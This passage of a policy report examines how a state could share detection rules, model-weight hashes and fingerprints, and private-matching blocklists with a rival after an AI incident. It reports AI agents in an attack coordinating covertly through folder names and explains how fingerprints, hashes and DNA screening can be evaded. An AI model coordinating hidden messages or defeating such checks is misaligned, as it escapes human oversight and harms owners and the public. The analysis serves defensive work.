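Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira as saying that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. A detection rule triggered only by real damage would have missed those commands. Looking for the simulations would catch them, but it would also flag many careful engineers who use the same setting, and a rival who saw the rule might infer that the agents checked consequences before acting.

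A numerical threshold can reveal a measurement. If State A advised State B to flag any account that performed more than five operations a second, State B could infer that State A had seen an agent work at least that fast. State A could hide this by choosing a lower threshold, but this would produce more false positives.

The agents' cooperation would have been the hardest ability to conceal. They passed messages to each other in the names of folders they created on the Artifactory server. A rule that searched folder names for messages would reveal that agents had learned to communicate in a way nobody had intended. State A could instead recommend an alarm for any account that creates far more folders than usual. That would hide the purpose of the folders, but a burst of ordinary software downloads might also trigger the alarm, and State B would not know what to look for when it went off.

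Even a few file names can reveal more than the sender intended. In early August Kane, a researcher who evaluates language models and has no particular experience in cybersecurity, asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to look for remaining public traces of the attack. The companies had removed the malicious files from their original locations, but in about a day Codex found copies of several in a public archive that automatically collected information about Hugging Face datasets. Some of the names matched those in Hugging Face's timeline, which helped Kane confirm that the files were genuine.

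The files included programs the agents had used to control Hugging Face's machines. Kane judged that nothing in them was still dangerous, and the archive has since been removed. The search was much easier than the year-long one for the malware behind the NSA's signatures, because Kane was looking for files from one recent, widely publicized attack. Before State A sends a rival the name of a malicious file, it should have an AI agent search for public copies, because the rival can do the same.

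## Hashes and fingerprints for stolen model weights

Around January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. The model's page listed the same prompt format that Mistral, a French AI company, used for its models. On one benchmark, the model came close to GPT-4, the leading model of the time. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published.

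The leaked copy was quantized, storing each weight less precisely so that the model could run on cheaper computers. A hash of Mistral's full-precision files would not have matched it. Within days another user had produced an unquantized version from the leaked files, and others later altered the model itself. *Senku 70B Full GGUF* is a version with further training. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* is an enlarged version that repeats some of the model's layers, the successive stages through which a model processes text. A hash of the leaked files would not have matched any of these versions.

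Miqu makes a good test case because Mistral confirmed the leak and anyone could examine the files. The more recent incident in Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) is less useful here because it concerned unauthorized access to a model rather than a copy of its weights.

### What a hash can find

A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes if each weight uses two bytes. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 letters and digits. If a thief changes a single weight by the smallest possible amount, about half of the bits in the hash change.

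Developers usually split a model this large into several files. If State A sends State B the hashes of 30 such files and someone then changes one weight, one hash no longer matches but the other 29 still do. Further training normally changes weights in every file, so none of the 30 match. But thieves sometimes train a small add-on and store it separately, so the original files still match.

Quantization also changes every hash, and there are many ways to quantize a model. Users offered the enlarged miqu in several quantized versions, with between 2.4 and 5 bits per weight. State A could run the most popular quantization programs on its own copy and add the resulting hashes to the list, which might catch thieves who used the default settings.

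### Reordering a network

A thief can also defeat a hash without changing the model's behavior. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, x and y, two hidden units and one output. Hidden unit A computes x + 2y and hidden unit B computes 3x − y, and each unit gives zero if its result is negative. The output is 4A + 5B. If both inputs are 1, A is 3, B is 2 and the output is 22.

The thief now swaps the two hidden units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them.

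| Version | Weights in the order the file stores them | Output when both inputs are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, −1, 4, 5 | 4 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 22 |
| Reordered | 3, −1, 1, 2, 5, 4 | 5 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 22 |

The two versions give the same output for every input, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. But the files differ, so their hashes are unrelated. In Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small model, a single layer has 14,336 hidden units of this kind. The number of ways to order them has more than 53,000 digits, so State A could not list all the possible hashes in advance.

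State A and State B could agree to sort the hidden units by some rule before computing a hash, which would undo the reordering. The thief could then rescale the weights, another disguise that *FNF* (2026) describes. In the small network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged. A little extra training would also defeat the sorted hash.

### Quantities that survive reordering

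Fingerprints use measurements that stay roughly the same after such changes. One measurement for the small network multiplies each hidden unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight and adds the results. The original network gives 4 × (1, 2) + 5 × (3, −1) = (19, 3). The reordered version gives the same result, as does a version with rescaled weights.

If further training moves the first weight from 1 to 1.1, the result becomes (19.4, 3), which points in almost the same direction as before. Cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two directions agree, would be above 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. Two unrelated large models would usually score close to 0.

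HuRef, a method from 2024, compares models using products of this kind. It works well after light retraining but not after heavy retraining, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), who compared Llama 2 with models that other developers had made from it in *REEF*. The similarity score was still above 0.99 after training on 1.8 billion more tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads, but fell to about 0.50 after 13 billion and to 0.23 after 700 billion. Pruned versions, from which developers had cut out parts of the network, scored between 0.35 and 0.61.

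It is less clear how well HuRef handles deliberate disguises. The products should cancel out reordering, and two of the three reordered models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored above 0.98, but the third, Llama 2, scored only 0.19. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) also found transformations that hide a derived model from HuRef.

Some fingerprints in this group are easy to compute on a large scale. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses singular values, numbers that describe how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs. Reordering the table's rows or columns does not change these values. A website could compute this fingerprint from the model's files without running the model.

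### Comparing how models process the same questions

Zhang and colleagues designed their own method, REEF, to work even after heavier changes. They give two models the same 200 questions and, for each question, record the list of numbers that each model computes partway through its layers. For each model, they then calculate how similar its lists are for every pair of questions, which gives a 200-by-200 table. If one model derives from the other, the two tables should look alike. The method also works when the models have different numbers of hidden units, because the tables are still the same size.

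In tests of REEF, models derived from Llama 2 scored 0.96 on average and unrelated models 0.24. REEF still recognized a model after 700 billion tokens of further training, after 90% of its weights were removed, and after its weights were reordered. Training a model specifically to evade REEF ruined its ability to use language.

These results have held up badly in one respect. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu et al., 2026) tested several fingerprints on 56 models from seven families. It used 98 pairs of related models and 672 pairs of unrelated ones, and counted any score of at least 0.5 as a match. The table includes TrFP, the method the paper introduces.

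| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognized | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | The weights themselves | 91.7% | 100% |
| HuRef | Products of weights | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Responses to the same questions | 100% | 0% |
| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

(Direct comparison could not handle quantized models at all, so its figures come from 84 related and 588 unrelated pairs.)

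REEF raised a false alarm on every unrelated pair. Tang and colleagues found two causes, one of which is a statistical bias that appears when the lists of numbers are long and there are few questions. Two sets of random numbers, with 8,192 numbers for each of 200 questions, scored 0.976. A corrected formula reduced the score to 0.001.

The correction did not solve the second problem, which is that separately trained models come to process questions in similar ways. Seven unrelated models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. Replacing the models' weights with random ones lowered the average from 0.69 to 0.46, so most of the similarity above that level seems to come from training. One small Qwen model was slightly closer to an unrelated model than to a related Qwen model.

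REEF may still be useful for ranking candidates, because related pairs scored 0.89 on average and unrelated pairs scored 0.73. An investigator with a short list of possible parent models could use the ranking as a lead, but a website could not use it to check every upload.

TrFP avoids the problem by measuring how each layer changes the numbers it receives. For each of 200 prompts, it records the size of the change at every layer, how that size differs from the previous layer's, and how far the numbers have moved from their starting point. These measurements are all lengths or differences between lengths, and reordering a list of numbers does not change its length. In the main test, related pairs scored 0.887 on average and unrelated pairs 0.248.

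A perfect score reported by a method's own designers deserves some caution, since REEF also separated the models cleanly in its first paper. The 672 unrelated pairs come from only seven families, so they aren't independent. Even if they were, zero false alarms in 672 tests would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, a website that checked a million models would get more than 4,000 false alarms.

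### A test with a known false-alarm rate

Zhu and colleagues can set the false-alarm rate in advance. Developers start training by filling a network with random numbers, so the order of the hidden units is arbitrary at first. If two developers start separately, the 500th unit in one model is no more likely to resemble the 500th unit in the other than to resemble any other unit there. But if one model derives from the other, its 500th unit usually still resembles the other model's 500th unit most.

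The researchers match each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and check how closely the two orders agree. This gives a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well by chance. They tested 21 models with the same design and found all 69 pairs that shared an origin, including one pair in which a model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

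They also tested miqu against Llama 2-70B. The p-value was less than about one in 10^307, too small for the computer to represent. Two other large models of the same design gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54, about what one would expect by chance. The result confirmed Mensch's account of where the model came from, but it could not show that miqu came from Mistral. The researchers would have needed Mistral's original weights to show that.

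If State B treated only p-values below one in a trillion as a match, it would expect one false alarm for every trillion unrelated models. This guarantee does not cover missed copies, and a thief can easily evade the test by reordering the hidden units after training.

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a thief apparently has to reorder both sets the same way to keep the model working. The researchers match the units of two models using one set, then again using the other. If the models are related, the two matchings agree even after the units have been reordered.

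This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for 141 unrelated pairs were spread about as evenly as chance would predict. It also gave no clear match for two models the researchers trained on the same data from different random starting points. It still recognized a model after they retrained any one of its 32 feed-forward sections from scratch, and it identified which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had reused in a smaller one.

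The test shows that two models share an origin, but not which came from which or whether both came from a third. If the stolen model were based on Llama 2, as miqu was, the test would also match thousands of legitimate models built on it, so State A would have to find a feature unique to its own version.

The test also treats a model as independent if someone trained it from a new random start on another model's answers, a process called distillation. A determined thief could hide a stolen model by distilling it, though this would cost far more than reordering, and the copy would probably be worse. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, describes weight-based fingerprints as typically weak against both distillation and merging, which combines several models into one.

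### Recognizing a model from its answers

All these methods need the suspect model's weights, but thieves who rent out a model let customers see only its answers. A developer can prepare for this by training its model to give a particular response to a secret prompt. For example, the developer can train the model on a random string of letters, then give a suspect model the first half and see whether it supplies the rest. If the second half has ten letters, an unrelated model has about one chance in 141 trillion of guessing it.

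The developer has to plant the mark before the theft. Mistral had apparently taken some precaution, since Mensch called the leaked version of miqu "watermarked", but he did not explain what kind of mark it was. Further training can sometimes remove a mark, so a model that fails to give the secret response may still be a stolen copy. *ImF* (2025) points out another weakness. The response often has little to do with the prompt, so thieves who monitored what their customers typed could notice the odd exchange and block it.

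Other methods do not require a planted mark. The tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) use a developer's record of the order of its model's training data, and check a suspect model for traces of that order. They require either a large amount of text from the suspect model or retraining several other models, but like the first version of Zhu and colleagues' test, they have a known false-alarm rate.

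They could also suit a state that wants to reveal little. To keep its training data private, a developer can disclose only part of the record, such as the order in which the model was trained on Wikipedia articles. State B would learn that the model was trained on Wikipedia, as most language models are.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

Fingerprint scores can also support an accusation that outsiders find hard to judge. On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights, for anyone to download. Four days later, an account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub saying that the model had an "extraordinary correlation" with Qwen 2.5-14B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

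The paper measured how widely the attention weights varied within each layer of a model. A model uses these weights to relate the words in a text to one another. The measurements gave each model a profile from its first layer to its last. The profiles of Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion.

But two profiles can have a high correlation without any shared weights. Suppose the measurements in four successive layers are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 10, 13, 15 and 20 in another. The correlation is 0.98 because both rise with depth. A score of 0.927 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how high unrelated models tend to score. Unrelated models averaged 0.73 on REEF in the 2026 comparison, so a high score can be misleading.

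A suspect model may derive from a stolen one even if the two differ in size, because developers sometimes build a larger model from a smaller one. SOLAR, for example, is a 48-layer model built from a 32-layer Mistral model.

HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the technology news site TMTPost. Huawei's research lab denied on July 5 that the model was "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own chips. The lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant rules, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is consistent with both accounts because it concerns the program that runs the model, which Huawei could have reused without the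 weights.

The accuser's identity was also unclear. zhangxinyue describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, while the version of the paper cited in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) lists six people. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

Both companies had published their weights, so anyone who doubted the analysis could apply a different test, such as the one Zhu and colleagues designed for reordered models. State A could not offer such a check without giving others access to its original weights. If it accused a company in State B of running the stolen model and published only a similarity score, the company could deny it, as Huawei did, and outsiders would have even less evidence for judging the dispute.

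### What each fingerprint gives away

A package that helps State B recognize the model has to contain some information about it. How much depends on the method.

| Artifact | What State B needs | What can defeat it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The suspect files | Any change to the files | Whether a copy is genuine |
| Weight products or singular values | The suspect's weights | Heavy retraining or pruning | Statistics of the model's weights, and possibly its dimensions |
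| REEF's table of similarities | The weights and enough computing power to run the model | Too many false alarms | Which questions the model processes in similar ways |
| TrFP's layer measurements | The weights and enough computing power to run the model | Possibly thieves who know the prompts | The number of layers and how much each one changes |
| Independence test | Both models' weights | Distillation | Part or all of the original model |
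| Secret prompts | A way to put questions to the model | Thieves who learn the prompts | How to remove or imitate the mark |

The hash is the safest to send, although State B's intelligence service could use it to check whether a copy it had bought was genuine.

TrFP's fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, but it reveals how many layers the model has. It contains three numbers for each prompt at each layer, so anyone who receives 48,000 numbers and 200 prompts can work out that the model has 80 layers. If another artifact revealed the width of the layers, State B could also estimate the number of weights, using a common rule of thumb for standard designs: multiply 12 by the number of layers and by the square of their width. With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this gives about 64 billion weights, close to the true figure for Llama 2-70B.

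REEF would reveal less about the design. It compares only the two tables of similarities, so State A could send its own table of 40,000 numbers along with the questions. The table is the same size for small and large models. However, REEF also wrongly flags innocent models more often than the other methods do.

These disclosures matter little if the thieves sell copies of the weights, because State B can buy one and count the layers itself. If the thieves only rent out access to the model, the fingerprint may be State B's only source for details like the layer count.

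The independence test is the hardest to share because whoever runs it needs both sets of weights. State A will not send its model to a rival. State B could send the suspect model to State A, but if the suspicion were wrong, State B would have given a rival the work of one of its own companies. Since the test can work on individual layers, State A could instead send the weights of a single layer, which would reveal a small part of the model and the layer's width.

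Sharing secret prompts is also dangerous because anyone who knows a prompt and its response can train the stolen model to answer differently, or block the prompt before it reaches the model. They can also train an innocent company's model to give the secret response, to frame the company for the theft. TrFP has a related weakness, since Tang and colleagues assume that the thief does not know which prompts the defender uses. If State B had contacts among the thieves, State A would have to assume that the thieves knew any prompts it sent to State B.

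State A could reduce this risk by planting many secret prompts and disclosing one at a time. It could also buy access to the thieves' service, run the check itself, and tell State B only the result, but State B would have to trust a rival's report. To make the result easier to believe, State A could publish a hash of the full list of prompts and responses beforehand. It could then prove later that it had not invented a pair to fit a suspect's answer.

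### Who could search for a stolen model

Websites that host models and companies that rent out cloud storage are in the best position to look for stolen weights. Checking hashes takes them little extra work, because they often compute hashes anyway to confirm that a file has arrived intact. Private matching could let them check without seeing State A's list.

Checking fingerprints takes much more work than checking hashes. Suppose users upload four petabytes to a large hosting site in a week, or about 28,600 copies of a 140-gigabyte model. One machine that reads a gigabyte a second would need about 46 days to read it all once. To use REEF or TrFP, the site would also have to run each model on the method's list of prompts. The site could save work by checking hashes first, then checking fingerprints that only require reading the weights, and then running only the models that still look suspicious.

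Cloud companies also cannot inspect files that a customer has encrypted with a key the company does not hold. On a private server, nobody outside can inspect the files. Investigators there would have to query the model through whatever service the thieves offer, or seize the machine and use hashes and fingerprints to identify what was on it.

Finding one copy of a model doesn't mean that anyone can recall the others. Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove miqu and only suggested that the person who posted it "might consider attribution". When users debated its removal in a thread titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one promised to upload it again if it disappeared. Another was already sharing it by torrent, which passes files directly between users' computers, so no single website can take them down.

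## Blocklists that can be searched but not read: DNA synthesis screening

Biologists who need a gene usually order it from a company that makes DNA to a customer's specification. Because a customer could order DNA from a dangerous virus, many companies compare each order with a list of hazardous sequences and refuse or investigate the matches. Screening is mostly voluntary, although the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance or legislation on it, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that members of one industry consortium screen about 80% of the DNA that companies make worldwide.

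The list is itself a hazard. Much of it comes from published research, but anyone with a full copy could learn which new threats experts take seriously and which orders would get through. Companies also want to keep their customers' sequences secret, because these may be commercially valuable. SecureDNA, the free system that Baum and colleagues built, lets a company check an order against the list without seeing the list or showing anyone the order. Cryptographers call this private matching. State A could use it to let State B search a blocklist that State A wants to keep secret.

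### Why hashing fails when entries are easy to guess

The simplest way to hide a list is to send only the hashes of its entries. This works for a file of model weights, because nobody can guess 140 gigabytes of numbers, but it does not work for short items.

Suppose State A hashes the addresses of 500 servers that the thieves use and sends State B the results. An IPv4 address, the older and still common kind of internet address, is a number between 0 and 4,294,967,295. State B can hash every possible address and note which results appear on the list. At 10 billion hashes a second, this would take 0.43 seconds and reveal all 500 addresses.

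Guessing the entries in a hashed list of DNA sequences takes longer, but not long enough to keep the list secret. DNA has four letters, and the shortest pieces that SecureDNA checks are 30 letters long, which allows about 1.15 billion billion combinations. The same computer would need three years and eight months to hash them all, and a thousand such computers would need 32 hours. Someone who started with sequences from public databases could find many of the entries much sooner.

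A keyed hash, which mixes a secret number into the calculation, would stop outsiders from guessing. But State B would need the key to hash its own items for comparison, and with the key it could guess as before.

### Hashes that tolerate small changes

An ordinary hash also misses an item that someone has altered slightly. Websites that search for known abusive images therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone crops or compresses an image. To stay similar, a perceptual hash has to preserve some information about what the image looks like.

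The leak is easy to see in aHash, a simple perceptual hash. In its usual form, it shrinks an image to an eight-by-eight grid of gray squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average. The resulting 64 bits are a very crude picture of the original.

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed to find images of child sexual abuse, uses a longer hash of 1,152 bits. Microsoft at first claimed that nobody could reconstruct an image from one, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024). But *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes an AI model that rebuilds approximate images from four kinds of perceptual hash. On average, those rebuilt from PhotoDNA and aHash were closest to the originals. A rebuilt image cannot be exact, because many images share the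 same hash, but even a rough likeness could harm the person in it.

Fingerprints of model weights involve the same tradeoff, since they keep working after a model is retrained only if they preserve measurements of it. A state that wants its list to catch altered items should expect the list to reveal more about them.

### Private matching step by step

SecureDNA avoids the guessing problem by keeping the key from both the company and the database. The company's software first cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and turns each piece into a number. Suppose one piece becomes the number 2.

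1. The software picks a random number, say 3, and raises 2 to that power, which gives 8. This step is called blinding, because it disguises the piece. The software sends the 8 to a key server.
2. The key server holds a secret key, say 5. It raises 8 to the fifth power and returns 32,768.
3. The software removes its disguise by taking the cube root, which gives 32. This is 2 to the fifth power, the keyed hash of the original piece. The company has obtained it without learning the key, and the key server has not seen the piece or the finished hash.
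4. The software sends the 32 to a database server, which holds the keyed hashes of all the hazardous pieces. The server looks for 32 in its table and reports whether it is there.

With numbers this small, anyone could see that 8 is 2 cubed and work out the key from 32. SecureDNA uses enormous numbers and arithmetic based on elliptic curves, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result.

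Anyone who stole the key could hash guesses freely, so SecureDNA splits it among several servers. In the example, the key 5 could be split into 2 on one server and 3 on another. The first server would return 8 squared, or 64, and the second 8 cubed, or 512. Multiplying these results gives 32,768 again, although neither server had the whole key.

The real system has five key servers, any three of which can answer a query. It uses a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir, one of SecureDNA's designers, published in 1979. The key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each server stores one other point on the curve. Three points determine the curve, but two are compatible with every possible key. SecureDNA normally replaces the key every one to two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three servers before the next change.

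| Party | What it sees | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| DNA company | Its own order and the answer | The rest of the list |
| Key servers | Disguised numbers | The order, the finished hash and the answer |
| Database server | Hashes, and which entries they match | The sequences behind the hashes |

In practice the answer is "accepted", "alert" or "denied". A laboratory with permission to work on a listed organism can attach an electronic certificate from its biosafety officer, and the system will then approve the order.

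The company also gets an explanation if the match is a publicly known hazard. Every entry was publicly known when Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) wrote an earlier draft with the same title. Giving an answer without an explanation matters more for threats that are not public. Baum and colleagues suggest that countries could one day use the system to screen for a new threat without publicly acknowledging it, which is close to what State A would want after an AI incident.

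### Repeated questions

Private matching cannot stop a user from guessing an item and checking whether it is on the blocklist, so SecureDNA limits how many pieces of DNA sequence each company can check in a day. The limit has to be high enough for honest users but too low for anyone to search every possible item.

For DNA, the gap between the two is large. SecureDNA's current hardware can check about four trillion letters a year, which amounts to roughly four trillion overlapping 30-letter pieces. Someone who used all of that capacity would still need almost 290,000 years to try every 30-letter combination. Well-chosen guesses would require far fewer tries, so limits still matter.

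A hidden list of internet addresses is much easier to uncover by trying every possibility than a list of DNA sequences. If State B could check a thousand addresses a day, trying all 4.3 billion would take almost 12,000 years, but a thousand checks would be too few to be useful to a large bank. At 100 million checks a day for State B's whole banking system, the search would take 43 days, and the thieves might still be using some of the servers on the list.

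A limit on queries also does not protect against a single well-aimed one. If State B's intelligence service wanted to know whether State A had discovered one of its servers, it would only have to query that server's address. The developers of the malware on the NSA's leaked list could recognize their own file names in the same way.

SecureDNA's limits also had a flaw, described in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025). The servers could not be sure which company was sending a query, so an attacker who had already compromised part of the system could get around the limits by posing as an honest company. The underlying cryptography was sound. Sherman and colleagues considered the risk low, partly because the attacker would probably learn only some of the list before someone noticed. SecureDNA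 adopted their correction, about five lines of code, in version 1.1.0.

SecureDNA's staff told Sherman and colleagues that they protect the list mainly by watching for unusual patterns of queries and cutting off whoever is responsible. The software for this is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how well it works. The staff also said that keeping the list secret was not very important, because most of the hazards on it are already public. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, because a much simpler system would be enough if secrecy didn't matter. They found that SecureDNA protects customers' orders more convincingly than it protects the list, whereas a state warning a rival would need to put protecting the list first.

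### What the sender could learn

Private matching can also leak information about the receiver. Whoever runs SecureDNA's database server can learn which of its entries an order has matched. If State A ran the server for a list of the thieves' addresses, it would find out whenever a bank in State B had contacted one of them, perhaps before State B's government did. State B might want to hide attacks on its banks from a rival.

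The receiver also has to trust a list it cannot read. State A could add the address of an ordinary business service, and State B's banks would block it without knowing why. State B could reduce this risk by first checking whether the list contains any addresses it depends on. It would still have no context for a match, and people can badly misread a match, as they did with the utility in Vermont.

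The two states could share control of the key. If each ran two of five key servers and a neutral organization ran the fifth, neither state could recover the key unless the neutral organization helped it. That organization could also run the database, so State A would not see the matches. But the servers would have to stay online for as long as State B needed the list. State B would lose access if the operators shut them down, whereas it could keep using a list of addresses even after relations collapsed.

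### A system with Chinese designers

SecureDNA shows that scientists from rival countries can build such a system together. The MIT Media Lab started the project in 2019, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, and a Swiss foundation now runs it. Its designers include researchers from Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, BGI Research, MIT, and universities in Denmark and Israel. Its blocklist covers organisms that China restricts as well as those on Western lists, and labels each entry with the regions that regulate it.

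The project avoided government money "to preserve international neutrality" (Baum et al., 2024 draft). An anonymous donor from mainland China paid for Tsinghua's part, and Western foundations paid for much of the rest.

This is better evidence about scientists than about governments, because neither the US nor the Chinese government had to give the other a secret, and both have an interest in stopping private individuals from making a pandemic virus. Baum and colleagues thought countries were unlikely to share records of suspicious orders with one another, so they proposed that a neutral system look for patterns across companies.

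### How well it works

Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 real orders from companies in the United States, Europe and China, totaling 67 million DNA letters. The system would have denied 0.27% of them. It caught every regulated sequence in the test. The team counted 30 false alarms, or one in 5,000 orders, all involving close relatives of listed viruses. They estimated that this rate would mean about four wrongly denied sequences a day worldwide.

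The 2024 draft reported no random false alarms in what appears to be the same set of orders, because the team did not then count those close relatives as mistakes. Both results come from the system's designers, who removed from the list any piece that also appears in a known harmless sequence. That should keep false alarms low for familiar DNA, but the test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar DNA.

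Screening is fast and inexpensive enough to be practical. A check takes less time than most web pages take to load. In a demonstration for customers with very large orders, the team screened 40 million letters in under ten minutes, which cost the customer 61 cents. Baum and colleagues expect the servers to cost $15,000 to $30,000 a year, and believe the current hardware could handle all the DNA that companies will make through 2029. A list of a few thousand server addresses would be far smaller, although banks might query it more often.

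SecureDNA protects only against orders placed with companies that use it. A government can make any DNA it wants, so the system is meant to stop everyone else from obtaining dangerous DNA.

### The 2025 fix for redesigned proteins

DNA screening is also one of the clearest examples of people distributing a fix before explaining the problem. Most screening tools look for similarity to known hazards. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft wondered whether AI protein design tools could produce versions of a known toxin that looked different to the software but might still work. They compared this to paraphrasing a sentence.

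They ran a first test that fall, while preparing for a workshop on AI and biology. Nearly all the redesigned sequences passed screening at four companies, according to The Tech (2025). At the workshop, the official who led biosecurity work at the White House's National Security Council advised them not to circulate their paper.

The researchers then spent ten months working confidentially with companies, biosecurity organizations and government officials, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025). They borrowed this approach from computer security, where people often keep a flaw secret until there is a patch. The larger test used about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned versions. The researchers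 never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

The makers of the screening tools had to see the designs to improve their software. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the group decided whom to tell. Jacob Beal, who develops one of the tools, thought it was safe to tell anyone who already had the skills to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because secrecy would not delay them for long.

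Only a small group of people learned the mechanism, because the much larger group of DNA companies using the screening tools needed just an artifact, the updated software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025) made the discovery public in *Science* on October 2, 2025, after companies had widely adopted the updates.

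The updated tools flagged 97% of the redesigned proteins, according to the review *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*. Wittmann and colleagues claim the improvement specifically for designs more likely to work like the originals, so the share for all designs may be lower. No single detection figure from before the update is directly comparable with the 97%. eWeek's headline, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, gives the worst case, and the first test covered only one toxin.

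In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues reported a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, dividing 5,505 of the redesigned sequences into fragments. Two of the four updated tools still performed well. Of the other two, one missed too many fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be able to make a protein that both works and escapes the updated screening. Wittmann and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as design tools improve.

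### Who can see the sensitive data

Other scientists needed the designs and software to check the work, but publishing them could have helped someone evade screening. Some of the people Microsoft consulted wanted everything public so that others could build on it, and some wanted to hold more back.

Microsoft gave the material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, which divides it into tiers by risk. The lowest tier contains summaries, the middle tiers sensitive technical data, and the highest the software for producing and testing the designs. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise to keep the material confidential.

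Microsoft also gave the organization an endowment to run the program permanently. The program has rules for releasing material when it is no longer dangerous and for handing it to another body if the organization closes. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally accept such an arrangement.

State A could use a similar arrangement to give outside experts the evidence behind a warning. The experts could then confirm to State B that the danger was real without passing on the details. But an expert's government might demand those details. Microsoft had the same concern about its Chinese security partners.

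### What carries over to AI incidents

Private matching works for items that both sides would record identically. In an AI incident, these include server addresses, domain names, account names, stolen passwords and hashes of stolen weight files. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations in July 2026 by comparing such items directly. Two rival states could make the same comparison privately, without either revealing a working access token that the other didn't already have. Tokens suit the method well because they are long and random. Ordinary passwords are easier to guess, so they would need strict query limits.

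The method can also catch some altered items if the sender predicts the changes. For selected pieces of hazardous DNA, SecureDNA's designers generate up to 10 million variants that might still work and add each one's hash to the database. State A could likewise add hashes of quantized copies of its weights, but it could not predict every way the thieves might retrain the model. Fingerprints would not fit into this system because comparing fingerprints means measuring how close two sets of numbers are, and SecureDNA's method can only detect whether two items are identical.

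Behavior is much harder to match. A rule about a data-processing program that starts a command line covers many events, with different program names, times and commands. To hash an event and look it up, State B would first need to know which details to keep, and those details are most of the rule.

The two states could instead describe each intrusion as a series of technique numbers from the MITRE ATT&CK catalog and hash the series. But if the catalog had 200 techniques, there would be only 8 million possible three-step series, and a computer could find the original by hashing them all in less than a thousandth of a second. Private matching with strict query limits would prevent this search. Even then, an agent could avoid a match by adding one step, and two analysts might classify the same step differently.

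Biologists have a similar problem with proteins that do not resemble any known hazard. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that screening tools predict what a protein does, starting with toxins, but Wittmann and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no such tool was ready for use. A tool that could recognize a new toxin might also help someone design one, so its makers might not want to share it. They could run it on their own servers, but companies would then have to send them their customers' orders. State B would be in the same position with a tool that recognized dangerous behavior by AI agents. If the tool ran on State A's servers, State B would have to send its security logs to a rival to use it.

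## Patches and filters that reveal the flaw they fix

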